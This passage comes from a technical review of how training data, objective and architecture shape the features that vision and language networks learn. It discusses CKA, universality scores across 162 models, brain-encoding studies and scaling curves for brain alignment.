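The network in the middle column represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically and puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart. The network in the right-hand column does the reverse. The correlation between the two networks' squared distances, taken over all pairs of inputs, is −1, although the networks have the same data, labels and architecture and give the same answers. Larger networks probably contain a mixture of both solutions, which is why the similarity between them is usually positive.

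### Features that displace one another

Changing how often things occur together in the data can remove a feature from what a network learns, even though the data still contain it. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with a small multilayer perceptron and inputs of 32 bits. Half of each input carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a difficult one, based on an exclusive or. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time in every version of the data. Only the easy feature's reliability varied, from 50% (useless) to 100%.

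When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it over the difficult feature, which predicted the label more accurately. A probe could recover the difficult feature well only when the network relied on it. The difficult feature was equally informative in every dataset, so it disappeared because the easy feature changed. Two datasets could therefore contain the same regularity and still produce different features, because one of them offers an easier substitute.

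In other cases the network learns both features, but one takes up more of its representation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that this imbalance can be large, and that features tend to dominate if they are simple, learned early or common in the data. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, adds that training a network on the harder feature first narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

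This is a problem for studies that compare datasets by CKA. Suppose that two networks represent the same two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each with a variance of 1. The first learned from data in which $a$ is common, and its activations are $(3a, b)$. The second learned from data in which $b$ is common, and its activations are $(a, 3b)$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{3^2 + 3^2}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 9^2}} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22$$

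Matching the features one at a time would give a correlation of 1 for both. The low CKA reflects a difference in how strongly the two networks represent the features. The opposite error is also possible. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a network that had learned to report both the easy and the difficult feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature.

### Different collections of natural images

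The early layers of convolutional networks differ little between networks trained on different sets of ordinary photographs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found similar early layers in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. These layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

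Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, looked at the weights instead of the activations of VGG, an older and fairly plain convolutional design. VGG's filters have a spatial part, which determines how a layer combines neighbouring positions, and a channel part, which determines how it combines the different activations at one position.

From the second layer on, almost the same small set of spatial patterns accounted for most of the variation among filters, regardless of layer, filter size or dataset. Networks trained on random labels also had these patterns, slightly distorted, so correct labels are not needed to produce them. With only one architecture, though, it is hard to say how much the patterns come from photographs and how much from convolution.

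Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters and let the networks learn only the channel part. Comparing these weights takes an extra step, because each network arranges its activations along its own arbitrary axes. If $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ are the activations of two networks for image $x$, the method looks for the matrix $A$ that best turns one into the other without stretching it:

$$\min_{A^\top A = I} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|A\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\|^2$$

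The same $A$ translates the next layer's weights from one network to the other. For each layer, they summarise the weights by a covariance matrix $C$, which records the directions that the neurons as a group respond to most. The similarity of two layers is

$$S(C_1, C_2) = \frac{\cos(C_1, C_2) - \cos(C_1, C_1^{\text{rot}})}{\cos(C_1, \hat{C}_1) - \cos(C_1, C_1^{\text{rot}})}$$

where $\cos$ is a version of cosine similarity for covariance matrices. $C_1^{\text{rot}}$ is a randomly rotated copy of $C_1$, so a score of 0 means no more similarity than chance. $\hat{C}_1$ is an estimate of $C_1$ from a fresh random sample of neurons, so a score of 1 means that two layers are as similar as sampling noise allows. Two networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts served as the seed baseline.

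The datasets were subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including two ImageNet subsets that shared no classes. Guth and Ménard shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels. For every pair of datasets, the most important directions in the weights were very similar over a range of layers. The similarity decreased gradually with depth, as expected if the last layers specialise in the classes of their own dataset.

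Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with true labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to networks trained on it with random labels. But two networks trained on different sets of random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. A network can't generalise from random labels, so it has to memorise the images, and memorising apparently requires its own reusable set of weights. The networks with random labels also trained four times as long, which could have contributed to the difference.

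In these networks, changing the objective affected the learned features more than changing the photographs did. But the photographs varied only modestly, since all the collections show everyday objects and shrinking the images removed most fine detail.

### Everyday photographs, satellite images and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tried a much larger change of distribution. They used DINOv3, which learns without labels, so changing the images didn't also change a set of classes. They trained three copies of the same 300-million-parameter vision transformer from scratch, each on ten million images. One copy was trained on everyday pictures from Instagram, street views and ImageNet, another on satellite images, and the third on fluorescence microscope images of cells.

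The study measured how well each model predicts brain activity, and not how similar the models are to one another. It used brain scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes, and magnetic recordings of four people who viewed 22,500 images. If $X$ holds a model's activations for the images and $Y$ the brain responses, the method finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

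where the second term discourages large weights. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual responses to images left out of the fit. Two further scores measure whether the model's layers follow the same order as brain regions and as the timing of brain responses.

All three models improved on all three scores during training. The networks trained on satellite images and cells therefore learned something that also helps to describe everyday scenes, which Raugel and colleagues take as a sign of universal visual features. But the model trained on everyday pictures scored significantly higher than the other two. Its advantage extended even to the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, so the image type seems to affect simple features as well as complex ones.

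Raugel and colleagues also compared four sizes of DINOv3 trained on 1.7 billion everyday pictures. The encoding score rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.107 with 1.1 billion. All these models are vision transformers, so the increase is an effect of size and gives little evidence about other differences in architecture.

As with the CLIP models, similar brain scores wouldn't show that the satellite model and the cell model had similar features. The people in the scanner saw everyday scenes, and only one of the three models was trained on images like those. A model may have a feature that works well on satellite images but responds erratically to a kitchen. A direct test would compare the three models with one another on all three kinds of image.

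Comparing models on several kinds of test image matters because similarity on one set doesn't always carry over to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that how consistently it carries over depends on the training objective. When one pair of vision models trained without labels is more alike than another such pair on one set of images, it tends to be more alike on other sets too. This pattern is less reliable for classifiers and for models trained on images and text.

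### Why broad datasets may agree when narrow ones don't

Two large collections of photographs taken by people have much in common even if they share no picture. Both contain edges, faces, trees and printed words, and a network trained on either must learn to tell thousands of things apart. A feature that helps with one collection will usually help with the other. A network trained on a narrow collection needs fewer features and can ignore whatever doesn't help. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on the pictures made of shapes, textures and colours, the labelled attribute became easier to decode than in an untrained network, and the others usually became harder to decode.

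There is also a mathematical argument. Many classifiers and language models turn the final representation $f(x)$ of an input into probabilities using a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Suppose that a second model with representation $f'$ and answer vectors $g'$ gives exactly the same probabilities. Comparing any answer $y$ with a fixed reference answer $y_0$ then gives

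$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x) \cdot \big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

Each additional answer supplies one more equation. If $f(x)$ has $d$ dimensions and there are $d$ answers whose differences from $y_0$ point in independent directions, we can stack these differences into square matrices $G$ and $G'$ and solve:

$$f(x) = G^{-1} G' f'(x)$$

The two representations are then the same up to a linear transformation, so a linear probe that finds a feature in $f$ has an equivalent in $f'$. The requirement of enough independent answers is a version of the diversity condition in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*.

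If a network with a 512-dimensional final layer only tells dogs from cats, there is one equation for 512 unknowns, which leaves 511 dimensions unconstrained. With 1,000 classes there are up to 999 equations, enough to fix the whole representation, and a language model can have many more because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The breadth of the inputs also matters. The equations hold only for inputs on which the models agree, so training on X-rays doesn't constrain how a network represents a street.

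The argument doesn't depend on architecture, so it may also explain why a transformer and a state-space model might end up with similar final representations. But it covers only the layer just before the output, and it assumes that the two models give identical probabilities. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that real models rarely meet this assumption.

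Two models can predict nearly the same probabilities even if their representations differ widely along a direction that hardly affects any answer. Features that are rarely useful are the most likely to lie along such directions, so models trained on two broad datasets should agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

The theory also affects how similarity should be measured. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, starts from the idea that a similarity measure should ignore any transformation that leaves a model's output probabilities unchanged. CKA is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others, so it can give a low score to two models that are equivalent under the theory, as in the example with $(3a, b)$ and $(a, 3b)$.

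### The missing comparison between language models

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of SAE features between language models that share an architecture but were trained on different corpora or languages. So there is still no measurement of the effect of changing the training text to compare with the small effect of replacing Pythia with Mamba.

The existing evidence on text is too coarse or too narrow to show how training data alone changes the features a model learns. Li, Vu and colleagues compared whole representations of very small models, not individual features. The experiments on numbers followed one feature closely, but used text that the researchers had scrambled.

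The experiment would be fairly simple with two English corpora, such as news and scientific papers. Both models would need the same tokenizer, and researchers would have to train both SAEs on the same mixture of text. If each SAE were trained on its own model's corpus, it could miss a feature that both models have because the feature is rare in that corpus. Researchers would also need to train a second model on each corpus with a different seed, since the seed baseline may depend on the text, just as it depended on the task in the image experiments.

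Different languages would make the comparison harder. Models trained only on French or only on English would each process the other language poorly. A low correlation on either language could then mean that the models have different features, or only that a shared feature fails to activate in one of them because the text is in an unfamiliar language. Researchers could instead give each model the same sentences in its own language. But the tokens wouldn't line up, so researchers would have to match features by how strongly they respond to whole sentences. This would obscure the simple single-token features that matched best between Pythia and Mamba.

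## Which factor best predicts overlap across many models?

Most of the experiments so far compared a few networks at a time. Researchers can also compare many public models to see which differences in design or training correlate with differences in features. These collections cover more designs than most laboratories could train, but the models usually differ in several ways at once. Large studies of image networks have reached different conclusions. The objective matters most in one, the training images in another, and no single factor stands out in a third.

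### How often a dimension recurs

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) found no decisive factor behind overlap among 162 models. These were 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which use perceptrons to move information between patches) and 3 hybrids. Every model processed the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and the researchers recorded the activations in the last layer before the output.

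These activations have different widths and coordinates, so the method starts from the similarities between photographs within each model. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are a model's activation vectors for images $i$ and $j$, their similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for two identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\sigma$, which the researchers chose separately for each model, sets how quickly it falls. They then approximated the whole table of similarities with 50 lists of numbers, none of them negative:

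$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension and contains a number for every photograph. A food dimension, for example, has high numbers for pictures of food and numbers near zero elsewhere. Two photographs count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. A dimension is therefore a feature in the sense that it gives each input a number, though it may not be a direction in the activations.

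Since every dimension is a list over the same photographs, dimensions from different models are directly comparable. Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model, using squared cosine similarity. The universality score of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average match across the other models,

$$U(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m' \neq m} s_{\text{adj}}\big(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

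where $M$ is the number of models and $\pi(k)$ is the partner of $k$ in model $m'$.

The researchers adjusted the matches for chance, because two lists without negative numbers always overlap a little, and overlap more when many of their entries are high. They shuffled the order of the photographs for one of the two models 1,000 times and rescaled the real matches against the shuffled ones, much as Gröger and colleagues do. A real match counts as zero unless it is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

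The 8,100 dimensions had scores between almost 0 and 0.54. In a revised version of the paper, Mahner and colleagues put these numbers in context by scoring dimensions that owe nothing to training:

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
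| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Surprisingly, the networks in the last row, which had 79 different designs and random weights, agreed with one another at least as well as the trained models did. But their dimensions hardly matched those of the trained models. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't show that networks have learned something, since it can also arise when broadly similar networks process the same photographs.

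Refitting the 50 dimensions to the same model from a new random start gave a median agreement of 0.84. This is a generous upper limit for agreement between models, because the network itself stays the same. The study didn't compare networks that differ only in their training seed, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.54 and 0.84 would appear between two such ResNet-50s.

### What the shared dimensions contain

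To find out what recurs across models, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The raters said whether the photographs shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the majority answer involved a concept.

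A dimension for prepared food had a universality score of 0.30, and one for green plants had 0.29. A dimension for round, often metallic objects such as dials and wheels had 0.15. A dimension that mixed animals, tools and landscapes with no common theme had 0.01.

Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two thirds of the time, so the labels are noisy. But a check without human raters led to the same conclusion. Dimensions that were easier to predict from word embeddings of the object names tended to be more universal (a rank correlation of 0.62). Universality was unrelated to how well simple image statistics, such as colour and contrast, predicted a dimension. Differences between kinds of object, such as dogs and chairs, accounted for 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with 29% in the least universal tenth.

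The emphasis on concepts is partly specific to the last layer. A tenth of the way through the networks, the average universality score was higher, at 0.377, but raters called only 3% of the dimensions purely semantic.

Removing a model-specific dimension worsened the approximation of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Two models can therefore share their dimensions for food and plants while differing in much of how they arrange the photographs.

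Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, also found a limited set of shared dimensions, using a more lenient test. They took the principal components of each layer, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component $d$, they tried to predict its activations from a weighted sum of all the activations in another network. The universality of the component is

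$$U_d = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,m})$$

where $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between the prediction from network $j$ and the actual activations on new images. A component can score high even if the other network spreads the same information over hundreds of units. Mahner and colleagues require a single matching dimension.

Even among 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initial weights, most components were still specific to one network. Chen and Bonner kept every component, including many with hardly any variance, so this result is less drastic than it sounds. The universal components tended to be those with the most variance. The larger study found that universal dimensions were no more important than others, but its 50 dimensions already excluded most minor variation, so the two findings may not conflict.

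In the last layer before the output, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. The similarities between photographs on these components correlated at 0.37 with the similarities between their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components. The shared components of untrained networks mostly tracked broad differences in brightness across the image, and their correlation with the captions was 0.05. This probably explains why untrained networks can agree so well with each other and so poorly with trained ones.

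### Changing one factor at a time

To test the possible causes, Mahner and colleagues averaged the 50 scores of each model and compared groups of models that were alike in other respects. They had planned five comparisons, so they multiplied each p-value by five to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm:

| What differs | Networks | Estimated effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture family | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
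| Visual task (Taskonomy) | 23 ResNet-50s | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Type of self-supervised objective | 10 ResNet-50s | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 ViTs | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 networks in matched families | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

ω² estimates what share of the variation between models the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

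The test of architecture compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids. Its F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 2.54 with 3 and 60 degrees of freedom. Without the correction for five comparisons, the p-value would have been about 0.065. The 95% interval for ω², the estimated share of variation explained by architecture, runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture may explain none of the variation or more than a quarter of it. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero because it subtracts the effect expected by chance.) The paper's abstract says that differences in architecture do not explain universality, but this result cannot establish that.

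The families are also loosely defined. The 34 convolutional networks include gMLP and gMixer, which are much closer to MLP-Mixers, and the transformers include PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple averaging. AlexNet and ConvNeXt are in the same group, though they were designed about a decade apart and trained very differently. This variation within groups makes a difference between them harder to detect.

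The comparison of captions and images has an estimated effect of 0.38, more than five times that of architecture, but nine networks are too few to distinguish it from chance. In a sample this small, a high p-value is little evidence against an effect. The self-supervised comparison has a similar problem. Objectives such as SimCLR, which compare altered copies of photographs, gave higher scores than objectives such as solving jigsaw puzzles. The difference was large but narrowly missed significance after the correction.

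The objective had a clear effect in Taskonomy, a set of ResNet-50s that learned different tasks from the same photographs. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks involving depth and three-dimensional shape, and then those trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image. The average score was 0.125 higher for the object classification network than for the denoising network. But all the Taskonomy groups scored low compared with the rest of the collection. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrow tasks, but the photographs are also narrow, because they show the insides of buildings.

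Object classification's advantage may come partly from which models are in the collection. At least 64 of the 162 models classify ImageNet photographs, so a new classifier has many similar models to match. If most of the networks estimated depth instead, the dimensions useful for depth would probably recur more often. Chen and Bonner give the extreme example of a set in which every network learns to count the red pixels in an image. That feature would be perfectly universal within the set even though it has no use elsewhere.

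Mahner and colleagues checked that their results didn't depend on particular models by rescoring the collection with random subsets of 32. The ranking of the models barely changed. But a random subset has roughly the same mix of objectives as the whole collection, so this check can't rule out that the mix affected the results.

Chen and Bonner looked for shared components within sets of networks. One set contained 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. Another contained nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. Like the 20 copies of ResNet-18, both sets had many idiosyncratic components and a small group that recurred in almost every network. This is good evidence that some features survive a change of architecture or task, but it doesn't show which change reduces overlap more, because the researchers didn't test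 the sets against one another. The ResNet-18 copies also can't serve as a seed baseline for the other sets, since they were trained on smaller images and had a different design.

Neither model size nor ImageNet accuracy predicted a model's average universality across the 162 models. Huh and colleagues expect models to converge as they improve, but average universality compares each model with the whole collection, including weak ones, so good models could become more like each other without becoming more like the average model.

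### Similar datasets and very different ones

The comparison between ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K showed almost no effect of data. But ImageNet-1K is essentially a subset of ImageNet-21K, so the six networks in each group had learned from overlapping photographs of similar things.

Mahner and colleagues also compared seven vision transformers that share an architecture and the CLIP objective but learned from different collections of captioned web images. The average scores of these seven were closer together than those of seven models drawn at random from the 162 (p = 0.009). Mahner's team takes this as evidence that the choice of training data made no substantial difference.

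That test is biased towards the conclusion, however. Seven randomly chosen models differ in architecture, objective and data, so they should vary more than seven models that differ only in data. The result suggests that replacing one huge web collection with another matters less than changing everything at once. A comparison with seven architectures trained on the same images would be more informative. The web collections also have similar content, and such a narrow choice of datasets makes data look unimportant.

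A more drastic change of data had a larger effect. In the revised paper, Mahner and colleagues scored four further networks with the same AlexNet-like architecture and the same self-supervised objective:

| Training images | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 0.056 |
| Scenes (Places-256) | 0.086 |
| Varied objects (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet-1K) | 0.106 |

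The network trained only on faces scored barely higher than untrained networks and about half as high as the two trained on varied objects, a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise scores 0.03, and after subtracting that baseline, the network trained on ImageNet scored roughly three times as high as the one trained on faces.

The comparison is limited because it used only one network per dataset, and the datasets differ in size as well as content. Size is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the face collection is more than twice as large as ImageNet-1K. The test photographs also show everyday objects, which may favour networks trained on such objects. The same concern applies to the results for models trained on satellite images and cells.

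Chen and Bonner ran a preliminary analysis of what may well be the same family of networks, trained on objects, complex scenes, faces or places. They emphasise that these networks still share some dimensions. The two findings are compatible, because a few dimensions can recur when the training data change even if the average overlap falls.

Further training can also raise the score without changing the architecture. In the revised paper, Mahner and colleagues compared nine models before and after extra training that brought the models' image similarities closer to human judgments. The average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with increases in eight of the nine models. This average increase is about as large as the difference between training on faces and training on varied objects.

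### An average can hide a family resemblance

The universality score measures how often a model's dimensions recur on average. It doesn't measure which models resemble each other. Suppose a collection has three convolutional networks and three transformers. Two networks of the same family match with a score of 0.6, and two of different families with a score of 0.2. Every network then has the same average:

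$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.2}{5} = 0.36$$

Comparing averages would show no effect of architecture, even though architecture completely determines which networks are alike. The same could happen with data or training objective.

Such a resemblance within families is less likely to be hidden in the real collection, because the families differ in size. With the same invented scores, 99 convolutional networks would average 0.46 and 51 transformers 0.33, because each convolutional network would be compared with more members of its own family. A resemblance this strong should have shown up in the averages, but a weaker one might not have, because the interval is wide.

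Mahner and colleagues also recalculated the scores using only models from other families. The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the old ones, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend mainly on models from the same family. But the rank correlation would stay high even if every score fell by the same amount, as one would expect if each family had a similar number of features found only in that family.

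*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measures CKA between every pair of 64 vision models (24 convolutional networks and 40 transformers). For each of three image datasets, it also maps the models so that those with similar patterns of CKA scores lie close together. On all three maps, the models trained on images and text formed one cluster, and most of the self-supervised models formed another. There were no obvious clusters by architecture or size.

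The clusters are more relevant than an average to the question of which models resemble each other. But they were identified by eye, and t-SNE, the method used to draw the maps, mainly preserves close neighbours. Architecture could have an effect within each cluster that isn't visible on a map dominated by the objective.

### Objective and data come together

The clusters may also reflect the training data, because public models with the same objective tend to share a kind of dataset. The paper's list of its 64 models makes this plain:

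| Objective | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | Larger collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Images and text | 0 | 0 | 14 |

All 14 models trained on images and text learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and none learned from ImageNet. Their resemblance could come from the captions, the content of the images or the number of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* calls this overlap a possible confounder.

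The models trained on ImageNet-1K can help separate the effect of labels from the effect of the images, because 21 of them learned with labels and 16 without. If those two groups still formed separate clusters, the choice of images couldn't be the reason. The nine ViTs that learned from images, captions or both allow a similar comparison, since their training data came from the same 15 million captioned images, but the results were inconclusive.

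*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measures how well the similarities between pairs of models on one dataset correlate with those on another, which is different from how similar the models are. Suppose three pairs of models have CKA scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on photographs of flowers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on medical images. The consistency is perfect because the order and the gaps are the same, although every pair is much less alike on the medical images. Across all pairs of datasets in the study, the correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest for self-supervised models, and architecture had little effect on it.

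To check this result, the study took a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each of the three objectives and compared these six reference models with the rest. The pattern was much the same for both architectures, so architecture is unlikely to explain the higher consistency of self-supervised models. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because the two reference models trained on text were also trained on web images.

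A smaller experiment in the same study kept the objective fixed. It used four convolutional designs, each with one version trained to classify ImageNet images and another trained to classify Places365 scenes. Similarities among the Places365 networks were more consistent across test datasets than those among the ImageNet networks. The study suggests that a narrower domain leaves fewer ways to solve the task. So data can also affect consistency, at least when the kind of training image differs and not just the number.

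### Predicting the brain is another outcome

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared how well 224 models predict brain responses to images. The training images mattered more than architecture, which made little difference when other factors were similar.

The choice of models can't explain much of the disagreement, because Mahner and colleagues took all but six of their 162 models from that collection. The studies more likely disagree because they measured different outcomes, brain prediction and universality. Two models can predict the brain equally well with different features, as the two CLIP models compared earlier might have done. A model can also get better at predicting the brain by learning a feature that few other models have, which would not increase its universality.

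The two outcomes are still related. Across the 162 models, average universality had a correlation of 0.74 with how well a model predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that responds to objects. That accounts for about 55% of the variation between models. The remaining 45% is large enough that training images could affect brain prediction without changing average universality much.

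The choice of datasets also matters. Conwell and colleagues included the networks trained on faces, scenes and objects, which Mahner and colleagues left out of their main set and analysed only in the revised paper. For those networks, the two studies broadly agree that more varied training images gave higher universality and, in the earlier study, better brain prediction.

### One vector per image

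The studies of recurrence and pairwise similarity also all reduce each image to a single vector, which makes an effect of architecture harder to find. Mahner and colleagues use the last layer before the output. Chen and Bonner keep only each unit's largest activation across the image. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* mostly averages over positions in convolutional networks and uses the class token in ViTs.

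This makes very different networks comparable, but it removes information about location, which is where convolutional networks and ViTs differ most clearly. A ViT that stores a summary of the image in a background patch and a ResNet that keeps its features on the object could produce nearly the same final vector. In these collections, architecture therefore has a small effect on which properties of the whole image a network represents, but this is little evidence about how the network arranges those properties before the final vector.

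### Comparing pairs of networks

A better test would not require any new training. Mahner and colleagues have published the 50 dimensions of all their models, which form 13,041 different pairs. For each pair of models $m$ and $m'$, one could average the matches between their dimensions to get a score $s_{mm'}$ and fit

$$s_{mm'} = \beta_0 + \beta_A A_{mm'} + \beta_D D_{mm'} + \beta_O O_{mm'} + \varepsilon_{mm'}$$

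where $A_{mm'}$ is 1 if the two models belong to the same architecture family and 0 otherwise, and $D_{mm'}$ and $O_{mm'}$ do the same for dataset and objective. The last term is whatever the three factors leave unexplained. Each coefficient estimates how much a shared architecture, dataset or objective adds to the match when the other two stay the same. Unlike a comparison of averages, this would detect families that share features only among themselves.

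Ordinary p-values would be far too small, because every model appears in 161 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Shuffling the labels among the models and refitting would give a fairer test. No formula can remove the uncertainty in the estimates where a particular objective and dataset nearly always occur together.

The eight networks trained on ImageNet or Places365 would be a smaller but better balanced sample, because every architecture occurs with both datasets. Of their 28 pairs, four share the architecture but not the data, 12 share the data but not the architecture, and 12 share neither. If networks with the same data were more alike than networks with the same architecture, data would matter more within this sample. But the comparison would favour data, because all four architectures are convolutional and the labels change along with the photographs.

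## Does more training erase the effect of architecture?

Most of the networks compared so far had finished training. If architecture has little effect on their features, the effect may always have been small, or training may have gradually removed it. In the second case, architecture acts as a prior, an initial bias that training data can outweigh, so networks with different architectures should start out different and become more alike as they train.

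### Architecture as a prior

Suppose that a network could solve its task with either of two features, $F$ or $G$. For a network with architecture $A$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it ends up with $F$:

$$\frac{P(F \mid D, A)}{P(G \mid D, A)} = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid G)} \times \frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(G \mid A)}$$

The architecture appears only in the last factor, the prior odds. Let these be 9 to 1 for one architecture and 1 to 9 for another, and let every training example fit $F$ 1.1 times as well as $G$. After $n$ examples, the data have multiplied both odds by $1.1^n$:

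| Examples | Chance of $F$, first architecture | Chance of $F$, second architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 96% | 22% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

The two odds still differ by a factor of 81, as they did at the start, but both networks now almost certainly use $F$.

This depends on the data favouring one feature. If both features fit the data equally well, the factor is 1 and the prior determines which one the network learns, however long training lasts. Hermann and Lampinen created this situation with images in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well.

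The analogy with Bayes' rule also has limits. An architecture can rule out a feature, which corresponds to a prior of zero that no amount of evidence can raise. For example, BagNets that process only small image patches can't represent how distant parts of an object fit together, whatever images they are trained on.

A network can also be able to represent a feature that is very hard for training to find. A Bayesian learner weighs every solution, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights and may never come near the best one. The LSTM could have represented numbers with the same vectors as the transformer, but it learned to separate even from odd numbers only after Fu and colleagues added residual connections.

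### Brain alignment before and during training

The largest controlled test of this idea in vision is Gokce and Schrimpf's *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025). They trained over 600 image classifiers from scratch, mostly on ImageNet or on EcoSet, which has over 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. They also trained on subsets of 1 to 300 images per category to see the effect of scarce data.

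They then tested how well a linear regression on each network's activations predicted recordings from four visual areas of the primate brain, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A separate behavioural score measured whether the network confused the same objects as primates.

ResNets and EfficientNets, both convolutional, matched the brain recordings fairly well before training. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed more data before their scores began to rise. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections, did best when data were scarce, but its lead shrank with more data. With enough training, all the families reached similar scores, as the prior hypothesis predicts.

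Across all the networks, the average score for the brain recordings followed the curve

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\, C^{-0.16}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. Ten times as much computation removes about 31% of the remaining distance to 0.48, the level at which scores stop improving. The curve for behaviour, $S = 1 - 1.4\, C^{-0.06}$, has no such ceiling below 1. Ten times as much computation removes only about 13% of the remaining distance, but that distance is larger, so behaviour keeps improving after the brain score has levelled off. Every untrained network scored almost zero on behaviour, so the head start applied only to the brain recordings.

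Convolution alone can't explain that head start, because ConvNeXt is convolutional too. ConvNeXts and vision transformers also followed their developers' training recipes, while the other networks shared a simpler one. This difference can't affect scores before training, but it may have contributed to the slower rise afterwards.

How quickly the gap closes also depends on the training objective. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, needed many more steps to reach a given score when it learned from labels than when it learned with SimCLR or DINO, which use no labels. The objective made little difference for ResNet-50.

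The choice of training images also mattered. A ResNet-18 trained on scenes from Places365 matched the brain less well than the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted, and training on handwritten digits barely raised the score.

As in the earlier brain comparisons, similar scores are weak evidence of similar features, especially since these scores level off at less than half of the maximum. Gokce and Schrimpf also used fully trained networks to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, so an untrained transformer might have scored higher with a different layer.

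Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues had already found this convergence in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They compared nine architectures using 62 images of objects. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted responses in human IT well.

ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes later experiments in which Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared dozens of wide, untrained networks with recordings from monkeys and humans. Some of the convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained models did.

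Vision transformers also score above zero before training. For the largest DINOv3 model, Raugel and colleagues report an average encoding score of 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it. The score reached half its final value after about 2% of training, but because it started at a third of its final value, only about a quarter of the rise had happened by then. Scores rose earliest in visual areas such as V1 and latest in the prefrontal cortex.

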